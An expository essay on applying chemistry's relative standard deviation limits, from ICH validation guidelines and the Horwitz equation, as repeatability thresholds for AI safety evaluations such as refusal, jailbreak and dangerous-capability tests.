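# Relative standard deviation limits from analytical chemistry as repeatability thresholds for AI safety evaluations

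## Repeated measurement in chemistry and in AI safety evaluation

The relative standard deviation (RSD) measures how widely repeated measurements scatter around their average. Analytical chemists, who measure how much of a substance a sample contains, use it to decide whether a test method is consistent enough to rely on, and they often set the largest acceptable RSD in advance. AI safety evaluations test whether a model will help someone do harm, or is capable of doing so. Their results also vary between runs, but they have no comparable limit.

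### One sample, six measurements

Suppose a chemist grinds some tablets to a powder, mixes it well and measures the drug content six times, weighing out a fresh portion each time. The results, in milligrams per tablet, are 248.1, 251.0, 249.5, 252.2, 248.8 and 250.4 (the numbers are made up). Their mean is 250.0. The standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}{n-1}}$$

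where $x_i$ is each result, $\bar{x}$ the mean and $n$ the number of results. The squared differences from the mean add up to 11.30. Dividing by 5 gives 2.26, and the square root of that is 1.50 mg. The RSD is the standard deviation as a share of the mean:

$$\text{RSD} = \frac{s}{\bar{x}} \times 100\% = \frac{1.50}{250.0} \times 100\% = 0.60\%$$

The relative standard deviation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so the milligrams cancel and a chemist can compare the scatter in measurements of a 250 mg tablet and a 5 mg tablet. Many fields call it the coefficient of variation, or CV.

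The fresh portions matter because reading one prepared vial six times would capture only the instrument's share of the scatter. University of Tartu's *Calculation of precision*, part of a course on validating laboratory methods, calls for independent replicates, which means repeating the entire process, including sample preparation. It gives the usual minimum as 6 to 15 replicates per material, depending on the guideline. With only six replicates, the 0.60% RSD in this example is a rough estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.5%.

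### Precision, robustness and bias

For drug testing, the standard vocabulary comes from the ICH, an international council in which regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on technical rules. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the current text as the *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023). Its glossary defines precision as the closeness of agreement between a series of measurements on the same homogeneous sample under prescribed conditions. Precision has three levels, which differ in how much changes between measurements.

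Repeatability is precision under the same operating conditions over a short time. The six tablet results are a repeatability test. The guideline's minimum for such a test is six determinations at the target concentration, or nine spread over the range of the method. Intermediate precision covers variation within one laboratory when the day, analyst, equipment or surrounding conditions change. Reproducibility is precision between laboratories, and measuring it requires a trial involving several of them.

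Robustness, a separate property, is a method's capacity to meet its performance criteria in normal use. Chemists usually test it while developing the method, by deliberately changing a setting, such as the instrument's flow rate or temperature, and checking whether the results still meet those criteria.

The spread of repeated measurements depends on what changes between them. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, collected seven weighings of a torc, an ancient neck ring, in the British Museum. Two records give 92 g. The other five, all made after conservators cleaned the torc with a scalpel and acid in 1991, lie between 87.2 g and 88.1 g. With a correction for small samples, the CV is 2.6% for all seven weighings, 0.5% for the four most recent, which were made on two different scales, and 0.1% for the two made on the same pocket scales. Most of the 2.6% therefore comes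 from the dirt and corrosion the torc lost, rather than from the weighing.

None of these figures measures bias, the difference between the average result and an accepted reference value. If the chemist calibrates the instrument against a standard solution that is 2% weaker than its label, every tablet result comes out about 2% too high, but the RSD stays at exactly 0.60% because the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor. To find the error, the chemist needs a reference material, which is a homogeneous, stable and well characterised sample whose content is already known. Measuring precision doesn't require a known content, so the Tartu course allows chemists to use any suitable homogeneous and stable material, certified or not.

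### Three kinds of safety evaluation

Refusal tests are the simplest kind of safety evaluation. The tester sends a model plainly harmful requests and counts how often it declines. Developers usually add harmless requests on sensitive subjects, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document released with the model, reports both a "safe completion rate", which is the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow, and a measure of needless refusals. The rate depends on the prompts as well as the model. OpenAI built the prompts around cases that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

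A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The usual result of a jailbreak test is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain harmful help, though some developers report the complement. OpenAI reported refusal rates on its cybersecurity jailbreaks of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which are equivalent to attack success rates of 8.5% and 41%. Other jailbreak tests let an attacker adapt over several turns and try again. In OpenAI's version, the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Small failure rates therefore matter, because a model that fails 1% of the time on independent attempts would get through 50 of them without a failure only about 60% of the time.

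Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do, regardless of whether it is willing to do it. Their subjects include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and the developer compares the results with a threshold that triggers stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two such thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

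Judgements based on safety evaluations affect how developers release models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers current tests generally insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

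### From a harmful request to a rate

Take a request for a phishing email that impersonates a bank. The model turns the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. A formula called the softmax converts the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature, $T$, controls how random the choice is. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service model with four options, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The columns below use the same scores at different temperatures.

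| Option | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

To pick a token, the software lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and draws a number from a pseudo-random generator. The generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always yields the same series of draws. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.50 falls in the first interval and selects "look up the order". At temperature 2, that interval ends at 0.453, so the same draw selects "escalate the case". The software then adds the chosen token to the input for the next step, so one different token early in the answer to the phishing request can change whether the rest becomes an apology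 or a draft of the email.

A person, a classifier or another language model judges the finished response. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts. A judge model labeled each response REFUSE if it declined, PARTIAL if it gave limited information with caveats, or COMPLY if it answered directly. The rate for each label is its count divided by the number of responses.

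The result of that division depends on how partial answers are counted and which model judges the responses. Larsen's first judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled 83.1% of responses from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B REFUSE, 10.9% PARTIAL and 5.9% COMPLY, so the share of harmful help is 5.9% if partial answers are excluded and 16.8% if they are included. When Larsen replaced that judge with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the refusal rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell to 79.3%. There is no reference value here to check either judge against, so the difference of 3.8 percentage points shows that they disagree but not which one is biased. A judge that mistook every hedged answer for a refusal could produce the same inflated refusal rate on every run.

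### Why a rerun can differ

At any temperature above zero, a new seed means new draws and possibly a new response. Fixing the seed removes this source of variation, at least in principle. Hydari and Iqbal argue that two copies of a model with the same weights, input and generator state compute the same probabilities, make the same draw and append the same token, so they start the next step in the same state. But a fixed seed only replays a single run. Six replays would have an RSD of zero, and the tester would learn nothing about other seeds, much as a chemist learns nothing about sample preparation from reading one display six times.

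The formula cannot take $T = 0$, so software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to choose the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) points out that evaluation setups and judge models commonly rely on greedy decoding being reproducible, but on real servers it often isn't.

Repeated runs of the same model can differ because of rounding. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in a 16-bit number format common in AI. The next number above 1 that this format can hold is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half of that step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half of the step and is rounded away. A server with many users processes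 their requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. The effect is usually too small to matter, but it can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. In one case from the paper, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another run "know" was less likely than "have" by a hundredth of a percentage point.

These small differences can add up to large ones. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition test had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the twelve combinations, but zero with 32-bit numbers. The two models that do not write out long reasoning varied by less than two points in the 16-bit format. Scores on a refusal test with short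 answers probably vary more like those of these two models, although Larsen found that some labels changed even at temperature zero, partly because of the judge.

Engineers can remove the batch effect by running the model in a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of this mode in software for running language models. Each test consisted of fifty trials under varying batch conditions. Normal mode produced between 1 and 18 distinct outputs per test, while deterministic mode always produced one and ran about 34% slower on average. A deterministic mode doesn't help when a provider updates the model between two runs, because the tester is then comparing measurements of two different objects, as the museum was after the torc was cleaned.

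The chemists' terms apply fairly easily to AI safety evaluations. Repeating a test with new seeds, on the same system and with the same prompts and judge, measures repeatability. Changing the hardware, the day or the judge within the same organisation measures intermediate precision, and having another organisation run the test measures reproducibility. Deliberately rewording the prompts or raising the temperature tests robustness. Belz argued for using definitions from metrology, the science of measurement, in language processing generally, and applied them to an essay-grading program that five teams had scored. Their eight results ranged from 0.680 to 0.732, with a CV of 3.8%, which Belz thought high for a score that a computer calculates.

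### How much disagreement is acceptable

Imagine a developer sends 200 harmful requests to a model, once each, and the judge finds harmful help in 12 responses, a rate of 6%. A colleague repeats the test the next morning with a different seed and gets 15, or 7.5%. If the company has promised to hold back any model above 7%, the decision to release depends on which run it uses. In practice there may be no second run, since Larsen describes a single response per prompt as the usual method.

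A drug company in this position would follow the ICH guideline and write a protocol before the validation study, stating the method's purpose and the acceptance criteria, which may differ with the purpose. It would then submit the resulting data to a regulator.

AI developers do some of this. OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreaks, and it cautions that its evaluations are "subject to some variation" and that changes in graders and datasets make older scores hard to compare. A confidence interval describes how uncertain a result is. Judging whether that is too uncertain for the decision at hand requires a limit, set by someone with the standing to do so, such as the developer, an outside evaluator or a government. Belz observed that normal CVs in the biosciences range from under 10% for enzyme assays to over 300% for some virus measurements, and expected that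 language processing would have to establish its own typical ranges over time.

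## How chemists set limits on relative standard deviation

Analytical chemistry has no single limit on relative standard deviation (RSD). A company that validates a drug assay proposes its own limit, regulators have agreed on one for measuring drugs in blood, and food chemists use a formula that predicts the RSD from the substance's concentration.

### A validation study, step by step

Suppose the chemist with the 250 mg tablets now has to validate the method for a regulator. Under ICH's *Validation of Analytical Procedures* (2023), the Q2(R2) guideline, the chemist first writes a protocol. It might state that the method will check batches before sale, over a range of 200 to 300 mg (80% to 120% of the declared content, ICH's example for an assay), with an RSD of at most 2%. Because the protocol sets the limit before testing, a chemist who finds an RSD of 2.4% can't decide afterwards that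 2.5% would have been good enough.

The laboratory next measures repeatability, using either six or more measurements at the full test concentration, as in the example that gave 0.60%, or nine or more across the range, such as three each at 200, 250 and 300 mg. Six results at one level give a better estimate of the scatter at that level, while nine results at three levels can reveal that a method works well at 250 mg but badly at 200 mg. The laboratory can also use the nine results to test accuracy, for which ICH suggests the same layout. In either design, the number of replicates per result should match routine practice. If the laboratory will normally report the average of two preparations, the study should examine averages of two, whose random scatter is smaller than that of single preparations by a factor of √2.

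For intermediate precision, ICH lets applicants choose which factors to vary, but they should base the choice on a risk assessment and on what the laboratory learned while developing the method. The chemist can vary several factors together. For example, one analyst could use the first instrument on Monday and another analyst the second instrument on Thursday, but those two sessions alone wouldn't show whether a difference came from the day, the analyst or the instrument. ICH therefore encourages designed experiments, which combine the factors in a planned pattern so that a statistician can separate their effects. A drug application usually doesn't need a trial between laboratories, but ICH recommends considering one when several sites will run the method or when a pharmacopoeia, an official book of drug standards, will adopt it.

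The chemist then calculates the standard deviation, the RSD and a confidence interval, and compares the interval with the criterion in the protocol. ICH says the interval should be "compatible with" the criterion unless the applicant can justify an exception. The results go into a validation report. If the company later changes the method or moves it to another laboratory, it may have to repeat some or all of the study.

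The Q2(R2) guideline sets no maximum RSD. Eurachem, a network of European laboratories, and IUPAC, the international union of chemists, set none either, according to University of Tartu's *Acceptance criteria*. The Tartu course says the criteria should suit each application. An RSD of 10% would be too large for an assay of tablets that must contain 95% to 105% of the declared dose, since most measurements of a tablet with exactly the declared dose would fall outside those limits. For an impurity that makes up 0.05% of a tablet and is allowed to reach 0.1%, the same RSD is a standard deviation of only 0.005 percentage points, so the measured value would almost never exceed the limit.

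### Fixed limits of 2%, 15% and 20%

Many drug laboratories require an RSD of no more than 2% for repeated assays of a product's active ingredient. This limit is a convention, so a company that writes it into a protocol still has to show that it suits the product.

The 15% limit is better supported. ICH's *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022), known as M10, covers measurements of drugs in blood, plasma and other biological samples when the results support a regulatory decision. For chromatography, which separates the components of a sample before measuring them, M10 limits the CV to 15% at each concentration tested, except the lowest concentration the method is meant to measure, where the limit is 20%. The average result must also be within 15% of the known concentration, or within 20% at the lowest level.

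To test this, the laboratory adds known amounts of the drug to drug-free plasma to make control samples at four concentrations, from the bottom of the measuring range to near the top. It measures each at least five times per run, in at least three runs over two or more days, for a minimum of 60 results. The limits apply both within each run and to the combined data from all runs, so they cover repeatability and a modest form of intermediate precision. The laboratory must include results outside the limits unless it has documented an obvious error.

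The limit is looser at the bottom of the range because of instrument noise. If σ is the standard deviation of the instrument's signal and S is the slope that relates signal to concentration, then σ/S is the standard deviation in units of concentration. ICH's Q2(R2) guideline allows a laboratory to estimate the lowest concentration it can detect as 3.3σ/S and the lowest it can quantify as 10σ/S. Dividing σ/S by these concentrations gives the RSD from signal noise alone, which is about 30% at the detection limit and 10% at the quantitation limit, and sample preparation adds further variation.

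M10 has wider limits for ligand binding assays, which measure a drug, usually a protein, by its attachment to an antibody or similar molecule. The CV may reach 20%, or 25% at both ends of the concentration range, and must be based on at least 90 results, from three replicates at each of five concentrations in six runs. M10 also limits the total error of these assays, which is the size of the bias plus the CV, to 30% in the middle of the range and 40% at the ends. A method with a bias of 18% and a CV of 18% in the middle of the range would meet the separate limits for bias and CV but fail the total error limit, because its total error is 36%.

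After validating a method, laboratories keep checking it by including control samples in every run of patient samples. For chromatography, at least two-thirds of the controls, and at least half at each concentration, must come within 15% of their known values. If they don't, the laboratory rejects the run and prepares all its samples again. It may put the same prepared samples through the instrument again only if it has identified a technical cause for the failure, such as an equipment fault. Otherwise, a laboratory with an imprecise method could rerun its samples until the controls happened to pass. In trials that compare two versions of a drug, the laboratory also may not remeasure a patient's sample because the first value looks odd beside the others, since selective remeasurement could bias the study.

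ICH does not derive the 15%, and it accepts departures that an applicant can justify scientifically. Other regulators use similar round numbers. The Tartu course, for example, cites European rules for residues in food that require a CV below 20%.

### The Horwitz equation

A flat percentage limit makes little allowance for how much harder it is to measure a trace of a substance than a large amount. William Horwitz, a chemist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), studied this effect in the results of collaborative trials. In these trials, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *The amazing Horwitz function* (2004), an organiser sends duplicate samples to several laboratories, which analyse them by one strictly defined method without knowing which samples are duplicates. The organiser then calculates how closely results agree within laboratories (repeatability) and between them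 (reproducibility).

Horwitz noticed that the reproducibility RSD doubled whenever the concentration fell by a factor of 100. It was about 2% for a pure substance, 4% for a substance that made up 1% of the sample and 8% at 0.01%. That pattern is enough to write down the equation. Let $C$ be the mass fraction, the mass of the substance divided by the mass of the sample, so that a pure substance has $C = 1$ and one part per million is $C = 10^{-6}$. The number of hundredfold dilutions from the pure substance is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10} C$, and each one doubles the RSD:

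$$\text{RSD}(\%) = 2 \times 2^{-\frac{1}{2}\log_{10} C} = 2\,C^{-\frac{1}{2}\log_{10} 2} \approx 2\,C^{-0.15}$$

One part per million is three 100-fold dilutions from a pure substance, so the predicted RSD is 2 × 2³ = 16%. One part per billion is 4.5 such dilutions away, which gives 2 × 2^4.5, or about 45%. Multiplying the RSD by the concentration $C$ gives the standard deviation, $\sigma_H = 0.02\,C^{0.8495}$, the form most of the literature uses.

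The equation has no term for the substance, the type of sample or the instrument. Trials from the 1920s fell on the same curve as trials from the 1990s, even though equipment had improved in between. The Royal Society of Chemistry also mentions a study of volcanic glass in which laboratories vaporised a few micrograms with a laser or probed the glass with electrons. The results lay close to the same curve, although Horwitz had drawn his data mostly from food.

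Chemists turned the prediction into a test by dividing the RSD found in a trial by the RSD the equation predicts. The result is the Horwitz ratio, or HorRat. If ten laboratories measure a pesticide at one part per million, where the equation predicts an RSD of 16%, and their reproducibility RSD is 12%, the HorRat is 12/16, or 0.75. *Horwitz ratio*, an entry in IUPAC's dictionary of chemical terms, gives 0.5 to 2.0 as the acceptable range in practice. At one part per million, this means an RSD between 8% and 32%.

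A ratio above 2 suggests that the method is faulty or its instructions are unclear. A ratio below 0.5 can mean that a practised group of laboratories used an excellent method, or that the results were not independent. If each laboratory reported the average of four measurements as a single result, the random scatter within laboratories would fall by half. If the participants compared results, or the organiser dropped values that did not fit, the scatter between laboratories would also shrink.

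The FDA uses the equation in its food laboratories. *Guidelines for the Validation of Chemical Methods* (FDA, 2019) lists the expected RSDs for concentrations from 1% down to one part per billion (ppb). The table compares them with the original equation.

| Concentration | Horwitz equation, between laboratories | FDA, between laboratories | FDA, within one laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
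| 0.1% | 5.7% | 6% | 3% |
| 100 ppm | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| 10 ppm | 11% | 11% | 6% |
| 1 ppm | 16% | 16% | 8% |
| 100 ppb | 23% | 22% | 11% |
| 10 ppb | 32% | 22% | 22% |
| 1 ppb | 45% | 22% | 22% |

A method passes between laboratories if its RSD is no more than twice the listed value. Within one laboratory, the FDA typically accepts anything from half the listed value to twice it. For most of the table the figure for one laboratory is about half the figure between laboratories. Thompson and Wood (2014), in *The ‘Horwitz ratio’*, found a similar relationship in food analysis: the median reproducibility standard deviation was close to twice the repeatability standard deviation, though the ratio varied widely and some methods had a much higher one. (Their title uses "Horwitz ratio" for this quantity, a usage that IUPAC discourages because it invites confusion with the HorRat.)

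This relationship helps in judging the customary 2% limit for drug assays. According to LCGC Europe, a magazine for chromatographers, laboratories that check a substance's purity by measuring its main component should expect a reproducibility RSD of 2%. The drug industry usually applies its 2% limit to repeated measurements in one laboratory, where the expected value would be nearer 1%. So if drug assays behave like food analyses, the limit allows about twice the typical scatter, which is also the most the HorRat range allows.

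The fixed limits and the equation differ widely for very dilute samples. One nanogram of a drug in a millilitre of plasma is roughly 1 ppb by mass. M10 allows a CV of 15% there, or 20% if this is the lowest level the method measures, while the FDA's food laboratories can accept 44% for a contaminant at 1 ppb. Part of the gap probably arises because a plasma method often measures a single drug, while a food method may have to measure many contaminants in samples as different as lettuce and cheese. The FDA calls its table a good starting point for many methods and says that no single set of criteria will suit them all.

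### Criticism of the equation

The FDA's figures differ from Horwitz's in the last two rows because laboratories do better than his equation predicts. *The Horwitz Function Revisited* (Thompson and Lowthian, 1997) tested the equation against 7,502 observations from trials held between 1915 and 1995. The data fit the equation well at concentrations down to about 10 ppb, but below that the laboratories agreed more closely than it predicts. *Recent trends in inter-laboratory precision at ppb and sub-ppb concentrations* (Thompson, 2000) examined nine newer studies of mycotoxins (poisons made by moulds), covering 47 test materials. Nearly all the results lay below the equation's curve, and a constant RSD of 22% described them better.

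Thompson's explanation is that a method as imprecise as the equation predicts would be useless at these levels. When the standard deviation is a third of the concentration, a chemist can barely tell whether the substance is there at all, and the equation passes that point at about 8 ppb. Laboratories that had to measure mycotoxins therefore found ways to agree. Thompson proposed keeping Horwitz's equation for the middle of the scale and replacing it at both ends:

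$$\sigma = \begin{cases} 0.22\,C & C < 1.2\times10^{-7} \\ 0.02\,C^{0.8495} & 1.2\times10^{-7} \le C \le 0.138 \\ 0.01\,C^{0.5} & C > 0.138 \end{cases}$$

The change affected scores in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories. Each laboratory's score is the difference between its result and an assigned value, divided by a standard deviation chosen in advance. A score between −2 and 2 normally counts as satisfactory. In one round, laboratories measured aflatoxin M1, a mycotoxin, in milk with an assigned value of 0.572 ppb. Horwitz's equation gives a standard deviation of 0.281 ppb at that level, which made all but one of the results comfortably satisfactory. The modified function gives 0.126 ppb, which made only about 81% satisfactory. The participants' actual standard deviation was 0.19 ppb, between the two.

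A broader complaint is that the equation has become too lenient everywhere. A referee raised it in *Discussion on the role of collaborative trials in determining fitness for purpose* (2013), an exchange that a chemistry journal published as a supplement. The referee observed that recent trials often have HorRats below 1 and suggested re-examining the equation. The authors replied that nobody had rigorously tested for such a trend. Even if it existed, they saw no reason to tighten the limit, because more careful work costs more and users of the results may not need the extra precision. They would reconsider if new technology made precise measurement much cheaper.

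"Observing how well a group of laboratories do perform" cannot establish how well they should, according to the same reply. This seems to be the most serious difficulty with deriving a limit from past performance. Horwitz described what laboratories had achieved, and a HorRat limit turns that description into a requirement. *A natural history of analytical methods* (Thompson, 1999) had defended this step by arguing that methods evolve to meet their users' needs, so the precision of the surviving methods indicates what is fit for purpose, at least in some branches of chemistry. The 2013 reply kept a version of this argument for collaborative trials, which test methods, but rejected it for proficiency tests, which test laboratories.

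The evolutionary argument is plausible for food analysis. Methods that are too imprecise cause disputes between buyers, sellers and inspectors, and methods that are needlessly precise cost too much, so both tend to disappear. This selection takes a long time and requires users who notice bad measurements. The mycotoxin results support the argument to some extent, since laboratories improved where the old precision was no longer useful. But the precision that survives selection isn't necessarily right for a new purpose.

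Chemists also lacked a theory of why the equation works. In its account, the Royal Society of Chemistry asked whether the exponent came from a physical law or from chemists' shared sense of what is good enough. It put the best-fitting exponent between 10 ppb and 10% at 0.824, slightly below Horwitz's 0.8495. Thompson (2022), in *Towards an explanation of the Horwitz function*, instead proposes that the curve results from pooling statistics from many trials, each of which usually covers a narrow range of concentrations. The pooled statistics follow Horwitz's curve from about 100 ppb to 10%, even if the individual methods obey a different and better-founded equation.

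If that is right, the curve describes a large population of methods and may describe any one of them poorly. *The Characteristic Function, a Method-Specific Alternative to the Horwitz Function* makes a similar point and recommends fitting a separate function to each method. A simple function of this type is $\sigma^2 = a^2 + (bC)^2$, where $a$ is a constant amount of noise and $b$ is the value the RSD approaches at high concentrations, where the noise hardly matters. As the concentration approaches zero, the RSD grows without limit, so the function has a natural detection limit, which Horwitz's equation lacks. A laboratory needs data at several concentrations to estimate $a$ and $b$, whereas Horwitz's equation needs only the concentration.

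### What six results can show

Any of these limits applies to an RSD that the laboratory has to estimate, often from very few results. Suppose six measurements of a drug in plasma have an RSD of 8%. That looks safely below 15%, but six results could agree this well by luck. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true RSD is approximately

$$\text{RSD}_{\text{upper}} = \text{RSD}_{\text{observed}} \times \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.05,\,n-1}}}$$

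where $n$ is the number of results and $\chi^2_{0.05,\,n-1}$ is the value that a chi-squared variable with $n-1$ degrees of freedom falls below 5% of the time. For six results this value is 1.145. Dividing 5 by 1.145 gives 4.37, the square root is 2.09, and the upper bound is 8% × 2.09 = 16.7%. The data are therefore consistent with a method that breaks the 15% limit.

| Number of results | Upper bound if the observed RSD is 8% | Highest observed RSD that keeps the bound within 15% |
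|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.7% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 13.2% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| 50 | 9.6% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 13.2% |

ICH's alternative of nine results at three concentrations is hardly better in this respect. The chemist has to estimate a mean at each concentration, which leaves six degrees of freedom instead of eight. If the true RSD is the same at all three concentrations, an observed RSD of 8% has an upper bound of 15.3%. The tablet assay's observed RSD of 0.60% has an upper bound of 1.25%, well below the customary 2% limit.

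A method's chance of passing therefore depends heavily on whether the limit applies to the observed RSD or to the upper bound. M10 applies its 15% limit to the observed RSD. With only six results, a method whose true RSD is 20% would pass that test about 27% of the time, and a method whose true RSD is 12% would fail it about 17% of the time. Requiring the upper bound to stay below 15% would cut the 20% method's chance of passing to between 1% and 2%. But a method with a true RSD of 10% would then fail about three times in four, and only more measurements would improve its chances. Q2(R2) calls for an interval "compatible with" the criterion, which could mean that the whole interval must lie below the limit or, more leniently, that part of it must.

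M10 requires more data than this for chromatography, at least 15 results per concentration, but these can come from as few as three runs. If most of the scatter is between runs, because of a fresh calibration or a different day, the 15 results provide little more information about it than three would. With three independent results, the upper bound is 4.4 times the observed RSD. The laboratory would need more runs to lower that bound, because more replicates within each run would barely help.

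The HorRat has the same weakness. A typical collaborative trial has 10 to 20 participants, and the Royal Society of Chemistry warns that the RSD from such a trial could easily be off by 30% in either direction. A method with a true HorRat of 1.6 could therefore come out at 1.1, below the limit, or at 2.1, above it.

For tests that only answer yes or no, chemists normally drop the RSD. ICH's table of validation tests calls for no precision study when a method merely identifies a substance or checks whether an impurity exceeds a limit. The FDA's guidelines for such methods limit the rates of false positives and false negatives instead. To show with confidence $1-\alpha$ that the rate of wrong answers is below $p$, a laboratory tests

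$$n = \frac{\log \alpha}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples, rounded up, and every answer must be right. For 95% confidence that a method misses fewer than 5% of contaminated samples, this means 59 contaminated samples without a miss. Lowering the acceptable rate to 1% raises the number to 299.

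## The case for one fixed percentage limit

A single number is the easiest thing to borrow from chemistry, like the 15% limit for measuring drugs in blood. A rule for safety evaluations might require evaluators to run a test six times with new seeds, report the average, and accept the result only if the RSD is at most 15%. Suppose a developer sends the same 200 harmful requests to a model six times, and the model gives harmful help with 12, 15, 11, 14, 13 and 13 of them. The mean is 13 requests, or 6.5%, and the standard deviation is 1.41 requests. The RSD is 10.9%, so the developer can accept the result.

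A fixed RSD limit would stop evaluators from sampling only one response per prompt, because calculating an RSD takes more than one run. An outsider could check the result with six numbers and a calculator, whereas a ratio like the HorRat would also need an equation that predicts the RSD. Because the RSD has no units, a government could in principle apply the same limit to jailbreak tests and virology exams. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but ICH didn't derive its 15% limit either, and drug regulators rely on it.

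The best argument for a limit is that it settles in advance what counts as agreement. *Quantified Reproducibility Assessment of NLP Results* (Belz, Popović and Mille, 2022) describes four teams that tried to repeat the published results of an essay-grading program. All four reported similarly large differences from the original scores, but only one concluded that the reproduction had failed. If the teams had agreed on a limit beforehand, they would have reached similar verdicts.

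Researchers have already used the RSD, also called the coefficient of variation (CV), in evaluating language software. Belz used it to measure how well published scores repeat, and *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) used it as a pass criterion for AI judges. Neither deals with refusal, jailbreak or dangerous-capability tests.

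### Measuring how well scores repeat

In metrology, repeatability and reproducibility are properties of measurements, not of programs or conclusions. *A Metrological Perspective on Reproducibility in NLP* (Belz, 2022) describes a measurement by its object (the program under test), the quantity of interest, and conditions such as the code, the computing environment, the test data and the team. The researcher first repeats the measurement with every known condition fixed to get a baseline coefficient of variation (CV). If the baseline is larger than desired, some condition has probably varied unnoticed, so the researcher looks for it, fixes it and repeats the measurement. The researcher then deliberately changes some conditions and compares the new CV with the baseline.

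Belz takes the difference between the two CVs as the effect of the change. This understates the effect if the sources of variation are independent, because variances add and standard deviations do not. With a baseline CV of 2% and a CV of 5% on varied hardware, the hardware would contribute √(5² − 2²), or 4.6%, instead of 3%.

Studies of language software rarely have more than a few repeats, and a standard deviation from a small sample is too low on average. Belz therefore corrects the CV twice:

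$$\text{CV}^* = \left(1+\frac{1}{4n}\right)\frac{s^*}{|\bar{x}|}, \qquad s^* = \frac{s}{c_4(n)}, \qquad c_4(n)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}}\;\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{\Gamma((n-1)/2)}$$

Here $s$ is the ordinary sample standard deviation, $n$ is the number of results, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The corrections raise the CV by 41% for two results and by about 7% for eight.

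The eight results for one version of the essay-grading program were 0.726, 0.680, 0.680, 0.722, 0.728, 0.680, 0.732 and 0.681, on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Their mean is 0.7036 and their standard deviation is 0.0251. Dividing the standard deviation by $c_4(8)$, which is 0.965, gives 0.0261, or 3.70% of the mean. Multiplying that percentage by 33/32 gives the CV* of 3.8% that Belz considered high.

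The eight scores behind the 3.8% fall into two groups, four at 0.680 or 0.681 and four between 0.722 and 0.732. The CV* is below 0.1% within the lower group and 0.7% within the upper group. Belz traces part of the gap to the computing environment. One researcher ran the original code with the original seed and got 0.680 on a Mac, but 0.722 in a Docker container, which packages a program together with the software it depends on. Under a 5% limit, the gap would have gone unnoticed, while a 2% limit would have given someone a reason to look for the cause.

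A looser limit can still catch a serious fault. Another version of the program, which used numerical representations of words and characters, had a CV* of 17.0%. Seven of its eight scores lay between 0.658 and 0.693, but the eighth, from a team that had rewritten the code in another programming language, was 0.391. Without that score, the CV* would be 2.5%.

The CV has no units, but it is still hard to compare across tests because it depends on where each scale starts. Two groups of people rated the clarity of computer-written football reports from 1 to 7, with averages of 5.64 and 6.30. Belz calculated a CV* of 11.0% from these figures, but 13.2% after subtracting 1 from each so that the scale began at zero. The groups disagree by the same amount in both cases, but a 12% limit would pass the first result and fail the second. Belz therefore shifts every scale to start at zero. *Reliability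 Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* repeats a recommendation not to use the CV at all for ordinal data, in which the numbers show only an order. Ratings from 1 to 7 are arguably ordinal.

### From one number to four kinds of result

In *QRA++*, Belz (2025) still uses the CV* for single scores but adds correlations for sets of scores and standard agreement statistics for labels. For conclusions about which system is better, Belz uses the share of system pairs that come out in the same order each time. A refusal test would need both an agreement statistic for its individual labels and a CV* for the rate calculated from them.

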